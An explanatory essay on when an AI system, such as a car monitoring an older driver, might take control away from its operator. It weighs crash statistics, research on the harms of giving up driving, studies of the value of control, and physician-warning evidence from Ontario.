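# When should an AI system take control away from a person for safety reasons?

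## What does it mean for a machine to take control away from a person?

Some machines can override the person operating them. A car can brake when its driver has not, an aircraft's software can limit how steeply a pilot raises the nose, and a powered wheelchair can halt short of a staircase. The designers of these machines decided in advance that, under certain conditions, a sensor reading should take priority over a human command. As artificial intelligence (AI) gets better at interpreting both roads and people, designers can go beyond intervening in single moments of danger and have the machine assess whether someone should be operating it at all.

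An 82-year-old woman with mild memory loss might still drive to the shops, her doctor and her sister's house. Cameras in her car face the road and her eyes, and software compares her driving this month with her driving last year. It detects that she now drifts out of her lane and brakes late. Depending on how engineers programmed it, the car could sound a warning, cap her speed at 40 miles an hour, brake for her, or steer to the kerb and stop. It could also keep the engine from starting the next morning until her doctor or daughter entered a code.

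She stands to lose *operational control*, a person's power to direct a machine moment by moment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control comes in levels, so someone can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The woman's goal is to see her sister. If her engine won't run but a bus passes her door, she loses control of the car but can still make the visit. If no bus runs, she loses the visit too. How much the loss matters to her therefore depends partly on what other transport her town has.

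*Revocation* means ending a person's operational control, for any length of time, without their agreement at that moment. A warning to a driver is not a revocation, because she can ignore it. A speed cap is a *restriction*, which limits how, when or where a person may operate a machine but leaves the rest of their control intact. Braking for the driver is a *temporary takeover*, a revocation that ends by itself within seconds or minutes. Requiring a code to start the engine is a *lasting revocation*, which holds until someone restores control, as when a state withdraws a driving licence. Stopping the car at the kerb could be either kind of revocation, depending on whether the driver can pull out again a minute later.

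Whether a response counts as a revocation depends on what the driver wants when it happens. Suppose she agreed two years ago, with her doctor present, that the car could lock itself if her driving got worse. If it locks on a morning when she wants to go out, that is still a revocation, because she loses control against her present wishes. Her earlier consent may help to justify it. The labels also don't rank the responses by severity. A speed cap that keeps her off the only road into town restricts her more than two seconds of automatic braking does.

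### Refusals and handovers

A machine that declines an order does not necessarily take control from anyone. If the woman asks a voice assistant to book a taxi and it declines, she can still phone the taxi firm or drive. The dead engine also looks like a refusal, and a manufacturer might prefer to call it one, but it takes away her means of driving. A fair test is whether the person can still do by hand what they could do before. By this test, a driverless taxi that refuses to enter a flooded street takes no control from its passenger, because the passenger was never driving.

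Engineers who write about transfers of control often mean the reverse case, in which a machine hands control to a person. For example, a partly automated car meets a situation its software can't handle, and the driver has to take over, even if unprepared. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what such a handover should communicate: the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. Work on software agents has a similar emphasis. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses rules for when an agent should act, request information, seek authorization or return control, and stresses that giving an agent more autonomy is no substitute for respecting the limits its user has chosen.

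In much of this work, the person outranks the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a human and an autonomous system that pass authority back and forth according to the costs of each being in charge. The human can take authority back without the machine's agreement, but the machine can gain it only by mutual agreement, so the model leaves out revocation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) makes the same ranking a design rule. Because people remain responsible for what the system does, they must be able to take full control, and automated responses should not override their commands. This rule protects *human override*, in which a person cancels what the machine has decided or begun to do.

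Engineers make an exception for speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves rapid physical hazards to automatic protection, because people respond too slowly to many collisions and losses of balance. Emergency braking fits this exception, but locking the woman's engine in her driveway does not, because another person has time to look into the situation. Taking control away for a lasting period therefore needs a justification other than speed.

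### Errors, fitness and capacity

The car makes a *false revocation* when it takes control from someone fit to keep it, and a *missed revocation* when it leaves control with someone unfit. With the same sensors, software that locks the engine on weaker evidence will produce more false revocations and fewer missed ones.

Both mistakes are hard to spot afterwards. If the car wrongly keeps the woman at home, nobody learns that she would have driven safely. If it wrongly lets her drive, she will probably arrive safely anyway, because even poor drivers complete most trips. Even a crash would not prove that the car should have stopped her, since fit drivers crash too. A manufacturer that judged its system by counting crashes would therefore miss most errors of both kinds.

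Both definitions depend on *fitness to drive*, the ability to drive safely. Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott (2026), in *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults*, describe it as the combined result of vision, other senses, cognition and movement. They point out that visual acuity, the letter-chart measure that licensing authorities rely on most, predicts crashes rather poorly by itself.

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. A clinician or a court judges it, usually by assessing four abilities, including understanding the relevant facts. It is distinct from fitness to drive, and someone can have either without the other. A man who has lost half his field of vision to a stroke may be unfit to drive but able to decide that he should stop. The woman of 82 may still drive her usual route safely, yet be unable to hold her doctor's advice in mind long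 enough to weigh it. Data on steering and braking are at best evidence of fitness to drive. Even if a car's software correctly classed her as unfit, its data would not show that she was unable to decide for herself to stop driving if someone explained the problem to her.

### Why driving, and where the comparison fails

Lasting revocation by an AI system is still rare, so there is little direct evidence of how it affects people. *Driving cessation* means stopping driving for good, whether by choice, on advice or by order. It is common, researchers have studied it for decades, and the stakes are similar. *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US roads agency, describes keeping a licence as "a sign of continuing independence" for older Americans. Xu and colleagues note that people who stop driving have higher risks of depression and isolation.

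Licensing systems also have counterparts to much of what the woman's car might do. Aimee Cox is a research scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety research organisation. Cox explains in *Older drivers* that police, physicians, relatives and licensing staff can all refer a driver for evaluation. The licensing agency may then test the driver's vision, knowledge or performance on the road, or consult a medical advisory board. Some drivers are then restricted from driving at night, on high-speed roads or outside a set area.

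The comparison is weakest on procedure. An authority usually withdraws a licence permanently, after an assessment, whereas a machine may act within seconds, by itself and on sensor data, without anyone hearing the driver's side. A locked engine also physically prevents a person from driving, while losing a licence only removes their permission. Without a licence, the woman could still drive her sister to hospital in an emergency and answer for it later. Some differences favour the machine, since a car can record every trip, while an examiner sees only one, and the car can return control within minutes.

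Cox reports that older drivers generally know their limitations and adjust to them. In an IIHS survey of 2,500 drivers aged 65 and over, those who reported impairments were more likely than others to make fewer trips, stay closer to home or avoid driving in the dark. Studies of driving cessation therefore include many people who chose to stop, and their experience may be a poor guide to being locked out. A revocation would chiefly target drivers who do not adjust, some of whom, Cox notes, have high levels of cognitive impairment. We can also learn almost nothing from driving cessation about two seconds of automatic braking. The record of machines that already take control temporarily is better evidence for such cases.

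### How often older drivers crash

According to FHWA's *Licensed Drivers* (2026), about 54.4 million Americans aged 65 or over held a licence in 2024, 23% of all licence holders. Among women aged 80 to 84, like the one in the example, 82% (3.4 million) held one. Licence-holding has grown fastest among people aged 80 and over. The share of them with a licence rose by about 16 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, and most of the increase was among women.

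Whether these drivers look dangerous depends on whether fatal crashes are measured per licence holder or per mile travelled. In 2023, drivers aged 65 and over had the lowest rate of involvement in fatal crashes per licence holder of any age group, according to *Older Population* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) shows that the rate per mile travelled rises from drivers' early seventies onwards.

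| Age | Licence holders, 2024, millions (FHWA) | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 licence holders, 2023 (NHTSA) | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 2022 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| 70–74 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| 75–79 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| 80–84 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| 85 and over | 4.6 | 18.4 | 7.9 |
| All ages | 239.8 | 23.6 | 2.5 |

For comparison, the rate per 100 million miles is 7.5 at ages 16 to 19 and 5.5 at ages 20 to 24.

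The two measures diverge because older people drive less. The rate per mile is closer to the risk of a single trip, which matters when a car might stop its driver. The rate per licence holder is closer to the harm that a year of someone's driving causes, which is what a lasting revocation would prevent. The per-mile figures probably exaggerate the danger older drivers pose somewhat. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) points out that older drivers tend to avoid highways and cover more of their distance on urban and other more hazardous roads.

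Fatal-crash rates also depend on both how often people crash and how easily they die when they do. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), drivers aged 80 and over had 432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, against 314 for drivers in their forties. The older drivers had 1.38 times as many crashes but 3.44 times as many fatal ones (3.85 against 1.12 per 100 million miles), so each of their crashes was about 2.5 times as likely to be fatal. Per mile, they killed only about 22% more people outside their own vehicles than drivers aged 30 to 59 did, and fewer than drivers under 30 did.

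That gap exists mostly because an older body is more likely to die from the same impact. Cox reports that IIHS identified this frailty as the main reason for older drivers' high death rates per mile in data for 2005 to 2008, and found similar results for 2016 to 2023. IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop* (2020) reports that in 2017, drivers in their seventies had fewer police-reported crashes per mile than drivers aged 35 to 54.

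These figures are all averages over everyone who still holds a licence or still drives, most of whom have no memory loss. NHTSA's *Older Drivers* advises that decisions about someone's ability to drive should never rest on age alone, and the agency's own figures support this. Women aged 80 to 84 had 11.15 fatal-crash involvements per 100,000 licence holders in 2023, slightly fewer than women aged 35 to 44. Any case for locking the car of the woman in the example has to rest on her memory and her driving, because her age adds very little to it.

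## What happens to older people who stop driving, and is losing control part of the harm?

Older people who have stopped driving tend to be more depressed, be less active and die sooner than people of similar age who still drive. *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults* (Chihuri, Mielenz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 16 studies comparing the two groups, 12 of which followed people over time. Five of the studies measured depressive symptoms in similar enough ways to pool, and in these the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.91 times as high among people who had stopped driving (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.27).

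The review's evidence on several of the more serious outcomes came from only one or two cohorts each. It cites Freeman and colleagues (2006), who followed 1,593 people in Salisbury, Maryland, and found that former drivers entered nursing homes and other long-term care at 4.85 times the rate of current drivers. Edwards and colleagues (2009) found that non-drivers were four to six times as likely as drivers to die within three years. O'Connor and colleagues (2013) found a 68% higher risk of death over five years. Mezuk and Rebok (2008) linked stopping to a 51% reduction in people's networks of friends and relatives over 13 years. Several other studies found worse physical functioning, and one found faster cognitive decline.

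Later reviews also link stopping driving to low mood. *The mental health outcomes of driving cessation for older people* (Liddle, Scott and colleagues, 2024) covered 42 studies and found links with depression, anxiety, distress and general mental health. In the interview studies it included, former drivers described grief and a long adjustment that some completed successfully and others got stuck in. *Understanding the relationship between driving cessation and depressive symptomology in older adults* reviewed 19 studies and found a significant link with depressive symptoms in more than 80% of them. Those studies did not specify how long ago people had stopped driving, so they can't show whether the symptoms fade.

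Mielenz, Jia and colleagues got a different result in a recent cohort study, *Impact of driving cessation on health-related quality of life trajectories*, which followed 2,990 American drivers aged 65 to 79 for up to five years. Among those who stopped driving, the ability to take part in social activities improved overall. But only 61 people stopped, and only 7.3% of those the researchers approached had joined the study, so the result may describe an unusually healthy and willing group.

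### What an odds ratio of 1.91 means

An odds ratio of 1.91 doesn't mean that former drivers are 1.91 times as likely to be depressed, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, in the largest of the five pooled studies, *Changes in driving patterns and worsening depressive symptoms among older adults* (Fonda and colleagues, 2001), 113 of the 330 people who had stopped driving were depressed (34%), compared with 888 of the 3,733 who still drove (24%), according to the counts that Chihuri and colleagues took from it.

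Among former drivers, 113 had depressive symptoms and 217 did not, which gives odds of 0.52. Among current drivers, 888 had symptoms and 2,845 did not, which gives odds of 0.31. The odds ratio is 1.67, but the risk is only 1.44 times as high for former drivers, a difference of about ten people in every hundred. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio above 1 is noticeably larger than the risk ratio. An odds ratio of 1.91 would raise a risk of 24% to 38%, and a risk of 10% to 17.5%. Chihuri and colleagues write that stopping "almost doubled the risk", but this describes the increase in the odds, and the risk rose by less.

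The other four studies compared average scores on a questionnaire about symptoms such as sadness and poor sleep, rather than counting depressed people. Chihuri and colleagues converted the gap in scores, measured in standard deviations, into an odds ratio by multiplying it by π/√3 and taking the exponential. By the same formula, the pooled odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. That is a modest shift in the average, and it could come from many people feeling slightly worse or from a few feeling much worse. A high score is also not a diagnosis of depression.

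The confidence interval accounts for chance but not bias. The pool contained only 554 people who had stopped driving, 330 of them from Fonda's study. The five results agreed closely, which makes a fluke unlikely, but they could also agree because the studies share a bias. The counts from Fonda's study are raw, with no adjustment for health, and the average scores from most of the others appear to be raw too. Four of the five studies did find a significant link in their own adjusted analyses, so adjustment doesn't remove the link, but 1.91 may overstate how strong it is after adjustment.

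### Does stopping cause the harm?

Suppose the 82-year-old woman from the earlier example stops driving in March and is depressed by October. Losing the car may have depressed her. But a small stroke in February may have impaired her driving and lowered her mood, which would be *confounding*, where a common cause produces both things. Or she may have been depressed since the winter and given up the car because she had lost interest in going out, which would be *reverse causation*. A survey taken in October would look the same in all three cases.

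There is good evidence that many people are ill or depressed before they stop driving. Park and Kang (2025), in *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, compared 2,379 current and 1,735 former drivers in a Korean national survey. People with diagnosed depression had 3.64 times the odds of having stopped, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.13 to 11.71. People with suspected cognitive impairment had 73% higher odds of having stopped, and none of the participants with Parkinson's disease still drove. The survey collected all its data at one time, so some people could have become depressed after they stopped driving.

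*How Are They Different?* (Han and Hwang, 2025) looked at 629 older Americans who already limited their own driving in 2014. The 127 who had stopped driving by 2018 had more dementia and depression than the 502 who continued, and rated their health worse. Depression also seems to affect driving. *Major Depressive Disorder and Driving Behavior Among Older Adults* (Babulal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 395 people and found that those with major depression braked and cornered hard more often and drove less predictably. The two groups did not differ in cognitive functioning at the start, and the researchers adjusted for medicines that impair driving.

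Given this last finding, the car in the example would probably flag depressed drivers more often than others if its software treats hard braking as a sign of unfitness. If stopping driving does worsen depression, the car would be locking out people whom the lockout is especially likely to harm.

Good cohort studies deal with part of the problem by enrolling people who still drive, recording their mood and health, and waiting for some of them to stop. Fonda and colleagues interviewed people three times. They identified who had stopped driving between the first and second interviews, then measured how symptoms changed between the second and third. Symptoms that appear after the second interview cannot have caused someone to stop before it.

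To make the groups they compare more alike, researchers usually adjust statistically for age, sex, education, illness and earlier depression. Some instead match people in one group with similar people in the other. In *Association between driving and depression in older adults*, women made up 86% of the non-drivers but only 33% of the drivers, and the non-drivers were almost four years older on average. After matching, the two groups had nearly the same average age and a similar share of women, but the comparison included only 126 of the 488 drivers.

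These methods account only for differences that were measured, as they stood on the day of measurement. A stroke between two interviews can make someone both stop driving and become depressed, but data from the first interview can't account for it. Questions such as "how would you rate your health?" also miss a good deal of illness. The results on death show how much this might matter. Both cohort studies adjusted for health at the start, yet one found a four- to sixfold risk and the other a 68% increase. Chihuri and colleagues note that participants in the cohort with the larger figure were less healthy to begin with. It seems much more likely that dying people stopped driving than that losing a car multiplied anyone's risk of death by four.

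The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. *Associations between driving cessation and mental health* (2024) used a large American survey from 2014 and 2016. People who drove little or not at all were less satisfied with life at any one time, but their driving status did not predict how their satisfaction changed. It did predict depressive symptoms over time. We would expect the satisfaction result if unhappier people had been more likely to stop driving. However, that result came from 1,931 people over two years, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

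Studies can also underestimate the harm of stopping driving. People who become very ill or depressed drop out of long studies, so some of the harm is never recorded. Researchers who adjust for health measured after someone stopped driving may remove part of the effect they are looking for, because stopping could have caused the poor health.

Stopping driving probably causes some depression. The link persists in studies that measured mood before people stopped, and having fewer outings and less company could plausibly explain it. The true effect is probably smaller than the pooled odds ratio suggests. The evidence that stopping causes entry into care or death is much weaker, because failing health leads so directly to both. A designer who counted all the excess deaths among former drivers as harm from locking the car would be making a serious mistake.

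### Chosen and forced cessation

A lasting driving ban imposed by an AI system would be more like being forced to stop driving than choosing to stop, and most cohort studies do not separate the two. *Turning off the Ignition*, a scoping review of 18 studies, concludes that people who plan the change fare better psychologically than people who are forced into it. Interview studies in the United Kingdom have similar findings. Musselwhite and Shergold (2013) interviewed 21 people and found that those who stopped after a sudden event that took the decision out of their hands tended to report a lower quality of life.

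Numerical comparisons of people who stopped driving voluntarily and involuntarily are scarce. Saxton (2015), in *A Preliminary Study of Differences Between Voluntary and Involuntary Retirement from Driving*, knew of no earlier study comparing the health effects. She sought 60 participants from rural Vermont but recruited only 18, whom she divided into people who had stopped willingly, reluctantly or under protest. The groups' depression scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.47), but their scores on a broader measure of mental health did (p = 0.04). With about six people in each group, the study could have missed even a large difference in depression, and the one difference it found could easily be due to chance.

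Even a large study would have trouble isolating the effect of being forced to stop driving. People who plan to stop usually have time, money, relatives nearby and enough insight to see the problem coming. People whom a doctor or an agency forces to stop are often sicker and more cognitively impaired, so they might do worse even if nobody had forced them. Formal warnings from doctors allow a clearer before-and-after comparison, and Redelmeier and colleagues (2012) found that emergency department visits for depression rose after such warnings in Ontario.

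For now, it is reasonable to assume that being forced to stop driving is at least as harmful as choosing to stop, but nobody has measured how much worse it is.

### Does other transport reduce the harm?

If the harm came only from being unable to get about, buses, bicycles and lifts should prevent much of it. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* (Hirai, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2020) is one of the more direct tests of this. It used data from the Japan Gerontological Evaluation Study (JAGES) on 2,844 people aged 65 and over who drove in 2006 or 2007. The researchers identified who had stopped by 2010 and followed everyone until late 2016. They counted functional limitation as beginning when someone qualified for public long-term care benefits or died.

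Of the 140 people who had stopped driving, 63 used public transport or a bicycle, and 77 travelled only when somebody else drove them. The last two columns give hazard ratios, which compare the rate at which each group developed limitations with the rate among current drivers.

| Group in 2010 | People | New limitations per 1,000 person-years | Hazard ratio before adjustment | Hazard ratio after adjustment (95% interval) |
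|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still driving | 2,704 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped, used public transport or bicycle | 63 | 82 | 2.31 | 1.69 (1.15–2.49) |
| Stopped, travelled only when others drove | 77 | 119 | 3.51 | 2.16 (1.51–3.10) |

The gradient is only limited evidence that other transport protects people. The adjusted intervals for the two groups of former drivers mostly overlap, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers also tested whether using buses or bicycles weakened the link between stopping driving and limitation, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.77). People who used buses or bicycles had a somewhat lower risk whether or not they still drove, perhaps because people need to be fairly fit to cycle or climb onto a bus.

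Health clearly accounts for much of the raw differences. In 2010, 36% of former drivers had poor physical function, against 16% of current drivers, and 12% scored as depressed, against 4.5%. Adjusting for these and other factors removed more than half of the excess risk among people who relied on lifts, and better measurements of health might well have removed more. But Hirai and colleagues measured health after people had stopped driving, so the adjustment may also have removed some of the harm that stopping caused. They also left out anyone who qualified for care benefits within a year of the 2010 survey, which was a sensible way to exclude people who had stopped because they were already seriously ill.

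Lifts do not seem to protect people's mood either. Fonda and colleagues found that former drivers whose husband or wife still drove were no less likely than other former drivers to become more depressed. Mezuk and Rebok found that access to other transport did not explain why former drivers' social networks shrank. Mielenz and colleagues had expected people with other transport to do better, but those people reported a large initial rise in fatigue after they stopped driving.

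The evidence on social contact is more encouraging. The Australian and New Zealand Mental Health Association published a summary of a study of 4,075 Australian women aged 76 to 87, *Depression and driving cessation in older women*. Women who stopped driving had poorer mental health than those who continued, but those who stayed socially active kept a good level of mental health. The direction of cause and effect is again uncertain, because depression makes people withdraw. Still, transport alone may help little if social activities, such as a weekly card game, have ended.

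### Lost mobility or lost control?

The disappointing results for lifts suggest a second kind of harm, the loss of control. A woman whose husband drives her keeps much of her mobility but loses a good deal of control, because she has to ask him, fit in with his plans and explain where she wants to go. Chihuri and colleagues cite an Australian cohort study (Windsor and colleagues, 2007) as suggesting that a perceived loss of control explains part of the link between stopping driving and depression. Liddle and colleagues list both a sense of control and available transport among the factors that affect how people fare.

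Older drivers often mention control and mobility together. For *Toward Safe and Confident Silver Drivers*, Kim and Sivangula (2024) interviewed 20 older drivers around New York. One enjoyed driving because "It gives independence rights. I can go anywhere." These benefits are hard to separate in cohort studies, since giving up the car usually reduces both. Experiments can change people's control while leaving their circumstances much the same, and the best-known ones took place in nursing homes.

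In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. The administrator told the 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for how they lived. They could choose a plant to look after and which of two nights to watch a film. He told the 44 residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They also received plants, but nurses watered them, and the staff chose each resident's film night.

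Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment rated 93% of the residents given more responsibility as improved overall, compared with 21% of the other group. The residents given more responsibility also reported being happier and more active. Both groups had plants and films, so these could not explain the difference.

Rodin and Langer (1977) followed up with the residents after 18 months in *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged*. Seven of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the other 44 (30%). They reported this difference as statistically significant, but published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the test and the difference fell short of the usual 5% threshold. A standard test on those counts gives a p value of about 0.09. Many accounts still repeat the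 halved death rate without the correction.

A more basic weakness is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so they compared two units rather than 91 independent people. A kinder nurse or a bout of influenza on one floor could have produced some of the difference. The talk also told one group that they were capable and the other that they would be cared for, so the groups differed in more than the small choices they were given. The experiment gives some reason to think that control affects wellbeing in old age, but it is poor evidence that control keeps people alive.

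A second experiment comes closer to revocation, because its participants gained control and then lost it. Richard Schulz (1976) randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups and arranged for students to visit three of the groups over two months. The first group chose the time and length of the visits. The second had no choice but knew the times in advance. The third received a similar amount of visiting without warning, and the fourth had no visits. The first two groups did about equally well on measures of health and activity, and both did better than the other two.

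The visits then ended. *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (Schulz and Barbara Hanusa, 1978) reported on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later. The groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the other two had stayed roughly stable. One of the stable groups had received unannounced visits and lost its visitors too, so the loss of company alone does not explain the decline. The groups began with ten people each and shrank over time, so a few illnesses could have changed the results.

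If the pattern is real, people who gain control and then lose it may end up worse off than if they had never had it. An older driver has typically controlled a car for fifty or sixty years. The decline also affected people who could predict their visits but not control them, which suggests that losing a dependable routine can do similar harm.

### What people will pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much money control is worth to people, apart from its results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) had participants play for money in pairs. One player could make a decision that affected both players' earnings or hand it to the other. The experimenters found the point at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounted to a lottery, with a set of possible payments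 and a chance of each. Later she put a cash value on each lottery with no decision attached.

On average, participants valued the lottery they had demanded in return for giving up the decision about 17% more highly than the one they faced if they kept it. They had earlier treated the two as equally good, so someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. The difference means that participants had been accepting worse prospects to stay in charge.

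David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar result using a different method. Participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The experimenters separately asked them how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Based on those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to earn the most money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

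Owens and colleagues separated the wish for control from overconfidence by asking about beliefs. Older drivers may have both. The drivers Kim and Sivangula interviewed all described themselves as competent, and problems with vision, memory and medication came up only when interviewers asked about particular difficulties. Better feedback might correct a driver's overconfidence, but a driver who fully accepted the feedback could still want to keep control.

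These experiments involved small sums and short sessions, and losing a bet is very different from losing a licence. They measure what people will pay to keep a decision, which need not match how much they suffer when somebody takes it away. Still, they show that many people value control even when it earns them nothing, and suggest that this value can be modest compared with the value of the outcome. If the proportions were similar for driving, which nobody has shown, most of the car's value to the woman would come from the visits it makes possible.

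### If the car takes over the steering but still makes the trip

Suppose the woman's car can drive itself. It stops letting her steer but still takes her to her sister's house whenever she asks. This is a lasting revocation of operational control, but she can still go where she likes. Losing the ability to steer should harm her much less than a dead engine would, at least if the harm from giving up driving comes largely from missed visits, errands and exercise.

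The finding about husbands and wives may not apply to self-driving cars, because a passenger in one need not ask a favour, wait for anyone or justify the journey. Hirai and colleagues classed bus users' travel as independent, even though they do not steer the bus, because they can go out without relying on someone to give them a lift. Many people may care more about deciding when and where they travel than about doing the driving. The cohort is too small to establish this, and some drivers will miss the driving itself.

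The details of such a system would then matter a great deal. A car that takes her anywhere at any hour would leave her most of her former freedom, but one that needs her daughter's approval for each journey, or goes only to the shops and the clinic, would take away control over her day as well as over the car. Schulz's results also give some reason to make the car's behaviour predictable. If it let her steer on some days but not others, she could neither rely on driving nor get used to living without it.

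A direct test would randomly assign people who have to stop driving to either ordinary help with transport or a self-driving car, and measure their mood before and for several years afterwards. Half of those given the car would choose their own journeys, while the other half would get the same number of journeys on a timetable set by someone else. If both halves did equally well, mobility would explain most of the car's benefit. If those who chose their journeys did better, designers would have good reason to let people keep making those choices when the car does the driving.

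## How much safety is gained by removing drivers?

The argument for accepting these harms is that removing unsafe drivers prevents crashes. The largest direct test comes from Ontario, where doctors must report patients whose medical condition may make driving dangerous. Since 2006, the province has paid doctors $36.25 per case and then sent the patient a warning letter (Emery, 2012, *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes*). Redelmeier and colleagues (2012) studied 100,075 adults who had received such warnings from 6,098 doctors.

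The patients' conditions included alcoholism, epilepsy, dementia, sleep disorders, stroke and diabetes, and 21% had five or more conditions that can affect driving. The typical patient was a man of 60, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012), so the results are not specific to old age. The researchers compared each patient's emergency department visits in the three years before the warning with those in the year after it, so a stable trait, such as a lifelong habit of speeding, could not explain a difference.

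DynaMed's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents*, a summary for clinicians, reports that visits for crashes in which the patient was driving fell from 4.76 to 2.73 per 1,000 people a year after a warning, still above the general population's rate of 1.98. Visits for depression rose from 19.15 to 23.91 per 1,000. Patients also made an average of 0.66 fewer visits to the doctor who had warned them. Their total visits to doctors did not fall, so many seem to have gone to another doctor.

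For every 1,000 people doctors warned, there were about two fewer visits for crashes in the following year and about five more for depression.

### Why two crashes and five depression visits don't cancel out

Subtracting one number from the other would treat every emergency visit as equally bad. A crash visit could be for a bruised shoulder or a broken spine, and a depression visit could be for a sleepless week or a suicide attempt. Judged by these visits alone, the warnings did more good than harm if the average crash visit was more than about 2.3 times as bad as the average depression visit. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how bad either kind of visit was.

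Both counts also leave out a lot. The crash figure covers only the warned patient's own visits, so it excludes other people hurt in the patient's crashes, such as cyclists. It probably also excludes people who die at the roadside, because they never reach an emergency department. The depression figure misses most people with depression, who never go to an emergency department about it, and the figures don't measure loneliness or missed outings. Gallardo (2012), in *When physicians report unfit drivers, crash rates go down, study shows*, quotes Redelmeier as saying that the warnings do about twice as much as modern trauma centres to save lives. But the main result is a fall in emergency visits, which doesn't show how many lives the warnings saved.

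### Would the crashes have fallen anyway?

The before-and-after comparison can be skewed by *regression to the mean*. If you pick people at an unusually bad moment, they tend to do better afterwards even if you do nothing. A doctor may be most likely to warn a patient who has just crashed, and someone who has just crashed is unlikely to crash again within a year.

Selection could still explain the fall in crashes, even though DynaMed reports that 98% of the warnings came before the patient had had a crash that led to an emergency visit. Crashes are so rare that the few patients who had one account for the entire earlier crash rate. The patients had 1,430 crashes in the three years before their warnings, and at the later rate they would have had about 820. If roughly 610 of the earlier crashes prompted a doctor's warning, selection alone could produce the whole fall, and those crashes would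 involve only about 0.6% of the patients.

*Physician Warnings in Psychiatry and the Risk of Road Trauma* (2016), a later study by Andrew Lustig and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. It covered 23,145 Ontario patients with a psychiatric or substance use disorder whose doctors had warned them about driving. The researchers separated the year just before the warning from the three years before that.

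| Period | Crashes as a driver leading to an emergency visit, per 1,000 patients a year |
|---|---|
| Two to four years before the warning | 11.8 |
| The year before the warning | 28.3 |
| The year after the warning | 8.2 |

The crash rate more than doubled just before the warning, so doctors were warning people who had recently been crashing unusually often. Compared with the earlier years, crashes fell by 31% after the warning. Including the bad year in the baseline would have made the fall look like 49%. The 31% figure is more credible, and it suggests that the larger study's 43% is too high.

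Even the 31% may not all be due to the warnings. Patients who become very ill often stop driving whether or not a doctor tells them to. Psychiatric hospital stays in the same group almost doubled, from 147 to 289 per 1,000 patients a year, and Lustig and colleagues accept that worsening illness could explain both changes. It could also explain the rise in depression visits in the larger study, though regression to the mean cannot, because people picked at a low point would tend to improve.

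The patients' injuries as passengers or pedestrians did not change, which suggests that the warnings had a real effect on driving. If the patients had just become too ill to leave the house, these injuries should have fallen too. Warnings probably do prevent some crashes, though fewer than two per 1,000 people a year.

It is less clear that removing drivers prevented these crashes. Redelmeier told Emery that only 10% to 30% of the people reported eventually had their licences suspended. If those people were about as dangerous as the rest and all stopped driving, suspensions would have cut crashes by 10% to 30%. Any further reduction must have come from people who kept their licences but drove less, drove more carefully or chose to stop. The researchers had no data on how much anyone drove. Much of the Ontario result therefore reflects warnings rather than suspensions.

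Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians* cites some studies that found no significant link between mandatory reporting laws and hospital stays after crashes, and others that linked reporting by doctors to fewer crashes and traffic violations. A law may do little if doctors don't follow it, and Lustig and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors report fewer than 5% of eligible patients.

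The gain also depends on how dangerous the removed drivers would have been. People with dementia do worse on road tests, yet studies that link medical records to licensing records have not found that drivers diagnosed with dementia crash more, according to *The Medical Referral Process and Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk for Drivers with Dementia*. Earlier studies could not account for drivers who had already lost their licences or had them restricted, so they may understate the danger. But a designer can't assume that removing drivers because of a diagnosis alone would prevent many crashes.

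### Japan's cognitive test

Since 2009, Japan has required drivers aged 75 and over to take a short test of memory and orientation in time when they renew their licences. At first, a poor result led to a medical examination only if the driver later broke a traffic law. From March 2017, anyone whose result suggested dementia had to see a doctor before renewing, and could lose their licence if diagnosed.

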